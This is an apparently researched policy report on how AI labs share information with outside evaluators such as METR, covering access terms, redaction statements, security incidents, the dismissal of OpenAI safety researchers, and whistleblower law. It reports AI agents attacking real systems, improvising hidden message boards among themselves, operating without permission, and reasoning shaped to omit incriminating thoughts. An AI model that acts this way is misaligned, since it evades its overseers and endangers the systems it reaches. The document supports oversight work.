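Irregular's plan to document each setup most directly addresses its misunderstanding with Anthropic. A useful document would name who checks the connection, who watches the run, and who at both companies can stop it. Irregular hasn't given that much detail. Woodward complained that Irregular's account gave no dates for the improvements and named nobody responsible for them. OpenAI was similarly vague in its August statement, promising to review its approach to notification and escalation in the coming weeks.

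None of the published rules clearly requires a lab to warn other organizations that test its model, or a tester to warn its other customers. Irregular wants clearer ways to share information between organizations but leaves the details for later. A contract could let a tester send all its customers a tearline, a summary with the confidential details removed, about any fault in its environment. It could also require the lab to tell every current tester within a day when a model has attacked a real system, even if the lab doesn't yet know why.

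A contractor can't take over every decision. The lab chooses whether to supply a model with its safeguards reduced, so a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta, not Irregular, how it authorizes this. The lab also has some influence over how much time testers have for checks. Irregular's evaluations typically take 48 to 72 hours and involve thousands of simulations. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the network, confirm that tasks are solvable and, ideally, spend a long time trying to break their own sandbox first. If labs don't allow more time for this, testers will be under pressure to skip the checks they have just agreed to make.

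## What outside reviewers may see and what staff may tell them

To learn what has been happening inside a lab, an outside reviewer has to read internal records and question staff, and the lab has to trust the reviewer with its secrets. Several labs have tried this since 2025, mostly with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews labs' safety claims. METR's reviews are the best public evidence on whether a lab can give outsiders wide access and still keep its secrets.

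### What METR has seen

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. In summer 2026, two METR staff members and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked from OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

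In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the break-ins by Anthropic's models. In October, it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The last column of the table combines these two arrangements.

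| | Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | OpenAI incident, 2026 | Anthropic, September and October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Materials seen | Unredacted report, an internal critique of it, sample test data, written answers | The labs' most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and information on how staff use and monitor AI | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 agent messages and files | Transcripts from the incidents and beyond, then internal tools |
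| Staff interviews | One structured interview, plus calls | Not stated in the summary | Nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information |
| Time allowed | About ten weeks | A one-month assessment window | Six days on site | Eight weeks for the incidents, extendable |
| Payment | Not stated | Not stated | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | Not stated |
| Redaction rights | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing | Each lab could remove non-public facts about itself but not veto the report | OpenAI could remove anything non-public except the scope and terms | Narrow categories set in advance, under the October terms |
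| Out of scope | Political bias, help for novices making bioweapons | Risks other than misaligned agents used inside the labs | Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and remedies | Not stated |

METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a lab for an assessment like the one at OpenAI, though it accepts free use of models. It can afford this because it has other funding, and its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026.

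The 2025 review illustrates what access can add. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its conclusions depended on and asked the company to confirm each one. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It seems that nobody had checked closely enough before METR asked, and there is no sign that anyone had hidden the problem.

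METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to see whether they would give the same ones. It had done only one such interview when it published. That employee's beliefs broadly matched the checklist, which is reassuring but not very strong evidence.

At OpenAI, Greenblatt and the METR staff got more access because they kept finding gaps. They first had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice and later gave them a much broader set. They substantially revised their report after each visit, so a report published after the first two days would have been noticeably worse.

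The scope of that investigation was a bigger limitation. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, none of them about whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. The agents' earlier message boards in training, which OpenAI staff had noticed in May, were out of scope. The reviewers heard about them anyway from several researchers, who mentioned that the models had been improvising message boards since at least that month. Conversations with staff can therefore help reviewers connect signs that they would not connect from a list of approved documents alone.

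Other testers have had much less freedom. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with testers at the time. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers regardless of the result, but they needed written approval before publishing, and had to keep the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract confidential. Under such a contract, a tester who saw the same odd behavior in an unreleased OpenAI model and another lab's model would need OpenAI's permission before telling the other lab what OpenAI's model did.

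Despite having confidential access, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

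### How METR certifies a redacted report

In 2025 Anthropic gave METR two versions of its risk report, one complete and one with confidential passages redacted, and asked for a public opinion on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had fairly balanced confidentiality against the public's interest, and whether any removed passage was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

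The only redactions METR considered material to its assessment concerned how much more computing power had gone into one model than into its predecessors, and how the next version differed. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figures. But at METR's suggestion, the public version told readers that Anthropic had shared an estimate with its reviewers. Anthropic also marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could tell which arguments had text missing.

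By 2026 METR was putting a short redaction statement at the top of its reports. For the OpenAI investigation, the reviewers first gave the company a private report with the full evidence. OpenAI then said what it wanted removed, and the reviewers considered whether their conclusions depended on it. If they did, the two sides looked for wording to describe the missing evidence without revealing it. If they had failed to agree, the reviewers would have used the statement to tell readers that something important was missing. A lab could still withhold facts under this arrangement, but it could not block that warning.

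The OpenAI report states that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when other experts' opinions would be most useful.

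Anthropic announced in October that it could require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. In the assessment published three weeks later, it had the right to remove anything non-public. The announcement and the assessment may rest on separate agreements, but it's too early to say whether the narrower terms have made METR's reports more informative.

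### What readers still take on trust

A redaction statement depends on the reviewer's judgment of what is important. METR admits that its judgment in the Frontier Risk Report was subjective, and that companies removed some interesting supporting details without METR noting it. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell what a less accommodating reviewer would have kept.

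Any company could also have left that review without the public knowing, as long as it did so before approving the use of its information. A lab that expected to look bad could have withdrawn this way, so the four that stayed may not be typical.

The statement covers only what the lab showed the reviewer. OpenAI's reviewers could ask for more data but could not search its systems themselves, and they could not question the model mainly responsible for the attack, which the company had closed off access to. As a partial check, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. If transcripts were missing for 10% of the messages, the chance that the sample would include none of those messages would be 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. The check would not reveal agents that never wrote on the board, and it relied on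 a copy of the board provided by OpenAI.

Labs could reduce the need for trust by letting a second evaluator see the same redacted evidence and write a separate opinion. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to Hugging Face, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But evaluators looking at different subjects don't check each other. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face might get some of this work, but her point about repeatable tests is sound because nobody outside METR and Anthropic can currently repeat the November assessment.

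### Keeping METR's secrets safe

An evaluator that works with several labs is an attractive target for thieves. On August 31, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year and described both as near misses.

The first began in March, when a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app, which the researcher had written with AI help, silently switched off its login check. An attacker got in and asked an agent for its API key, the password that lets software use a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

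METR took so long to notice partly because its own tests use models heavily and often produce strange errors. OpenAI's responders had the same difficulty with suspicious activity during a hacking test. METR also had no spending limit on the key, and nobody was paying a bill that might have revealed the theft.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, systematically probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of its test results. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but it held some data from restricted models. The attackers tried that route in passing but apparently never found the flaw. METR took the service down when it first learned of the attacks, then restored it a few days later without noticing the problem. An independent security researcher found the flaw and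 reported it.

METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added monitoring. The evidence for all of this comes from METR and the consultants it employs. Still, the May incident came close enough to exposing sensitive information to show that the earlier warning about insecure outside reviewers described a real risk.

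When reviewers work on the lab's own machines, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, fewer records have to leave the building, which removes much of this risk. The reviewers themselves could still leak secrets. At the earlier illustrative rate of 0.5% per reader each year, six reviewers would have about a 3% yearly chance of leaking a secret that nobody else knew. If 200 employees already knew it, adding the six would raise the yearly chance of a leak by only about one percentage point, from 63% to 64%. If a leak cost $500 million, the expected cost of adding them would be about $5 million a year, which a lab could reasonably accept if the reviewers find things its own staff miss.

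METR also protects secrets by limiting what its own staff can see. It has six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). Only the researchers testing a model can see what it writes. Staff are also supposed to avoid confirming that they don't have access to something, because a series of such answers would reveal what they do have access to.

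These rules are sensible, but they recreate the labs' problem inside METR. Suppose a researcher testing one lab's model sees an agent leave notes for other agents, and a colleague sees the same thing in another lab's model. They might not know they have anything to compare. In the 2025 review, METR was later able to relax its internal barrier and discuss the material with the rest of its core staff, and the Frontier Risk Report brought together evidence from four labs. An evaluator probably needs its own integrator, with the labs' permission to compare records across labs.

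### Test results that the lab itself can't read

In some government tests, the lab knows less about the results than the tester does. The main example is nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024. US law makes information about how to design a nuclear weapon secret no matter who produces it, so a chatbot's correct answer could be classified.

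Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 said that the company did not run its own nuclear-risk tests. Anthropic did not publish NNSA's results, and the agency gave it only high-level metrics and guidance. A safety committee at the lab could learn from these that one model was more worrying than another, but not necessarily which answers had caused the concern.

The difficulty is similar to the one at Oak Ridge, where workers handled uranium without knowing what would make it explode. An alignment tester who saw a model keep returning to an obscure question about metals might not know that it mattered. An NNSA specialist would see why at once but wouldn't normally have access to the lab's logs.

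The agency has found a partial solution, which works like a tearline report. It gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list was kept to a level of secrecy that the company's staff were allowed to handle. Anthropic used it to build a filter, and said in August 2025 that the filter had sorted test conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary trials. Because the filter depends on the list, it can't screen for dangers that the agency considers too secret to hint at.

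A lab could go further by getting security clearances for one or two integrators, who would read the detailed results and compare them with the lab's own records. They often wouldn't be allowed to tell their colleagues why they were worried, so a skeptical manager could dismiss their warnings unless the integrators also had the authority to pause a model without explaining why.

Labs can withhold models from governments too. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, which was limited to selected American organizations. In 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and changed its defenses because of what they found. A later test can find the same flaws, but by then the best opportunity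 to fix them has passed. Withholding the model also excluded a tester that had recently found a link between two labs' agents that neither lab could have seen alone.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Formal access is much less useful if employees are afraid to talk. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

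OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They were accused of sharing it with an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Sinkewicz (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI later called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not say publicly what each researcher had done.

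The researchers deny wrongdoing, and each describes a different case. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI itself has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

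Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter from Korbak and colleagues to OpenAI's oversight bodies says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three deny being the source of a leak to The Information about OpenAI's Astra model.

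An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, though it may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees. The researchers are defending their reputations. Their cases also differ enough that OpenAI could be right about one and wrong about another.

The letter makes one useful point that OpenAI could accept without conceding anything about the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues write that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". If so, OpenAI asked an employee to build trust with outside reviewers before it had settled what he could tell them. Staff who don't know what they may share will tend to share much less than the rules allow, like the FBI analyst who thought the wall was stricter than it was.

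The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, and OpenAI chose METR, among other organizations, for its embedded assessments in November. Whether OpenAI's employees still speak to METR as openly as they did in August is unknown, and METR would have trouble measuring this because people rarely disclose that they are withholding something.

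Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is better than leaving each employee to guess. Anthropic could improve the guidance by listing the subjects that need approval, naming someone who can give it the same day, and promising to correct honest mistakes before considering dismissal.

### Who can report a danger, and to whom

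The law protects some employees who report a danger, but it does little to protect routine conversations with an evaluator. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. The European Union's AI Act relies on an older, general whistleblower directive, which has covered reports of violations of the Act since August 2, 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
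| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a violation through their work, including contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Actual or reasonably suspected violations of the AI Act |
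| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem | The company's internal channel, national authorities or EU bodies, and the public in limited circumstances |

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against these employees or using contracts to silence them. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to be right.

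That standard is sensible for someone who already understands the danger, but it works poorly for a distributed anomaly. In the earlier example with five reviewers, someone who had found only one sign could hardly call a 0.3% chance a specific and substantial danger. All five signs together might meet the standard, but someone would first have to combine them. The law therefore protects the person who has worked out what is wrong better than the people who each supplied part of the evidence.

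SB 53's special protections also leave out many people who might have some of this information. A security engineer may or may not count as responsible for catastrophic risk, and the protections do not extend to contractors. Employees outside the covered group can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a manager, but an AI system can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law.

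SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report these dangers internally. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This lets employees bypass an obstructive manager, though three months is a long time if an agent is already outside the company's control. The law doesn't require labs to open the channel to all staff and contractors or to accept reports of small, ambiguous signs, but it allows them to do both.

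The European rules would cover more of the people in the incidents of 2026, including the staff of a testing contractor. Employees can go straight to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But they must have grounds to suspect a violation. The rules also work through the laws of EU countries, so it isn't clear how much they would help an employee in San Francisco.

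METR has used its access to look for warnings that employees raised internally. In the 2025 review, it asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. There may have been nothing to report, or people may have been unwilling to report it. METR also had to rely on the company to say which reports existed.

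Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive names a private evaluator such as METR as a recipient of protected reports. An employee who answers METR's questions therefore depends mostly on the lab's own policies and its contract with METR for protection. That contract could forbid the lab from punishing anyone for answering METR's questions in good faith, and require the lab to tell METR if it dismisses an employee who was helping with a review.
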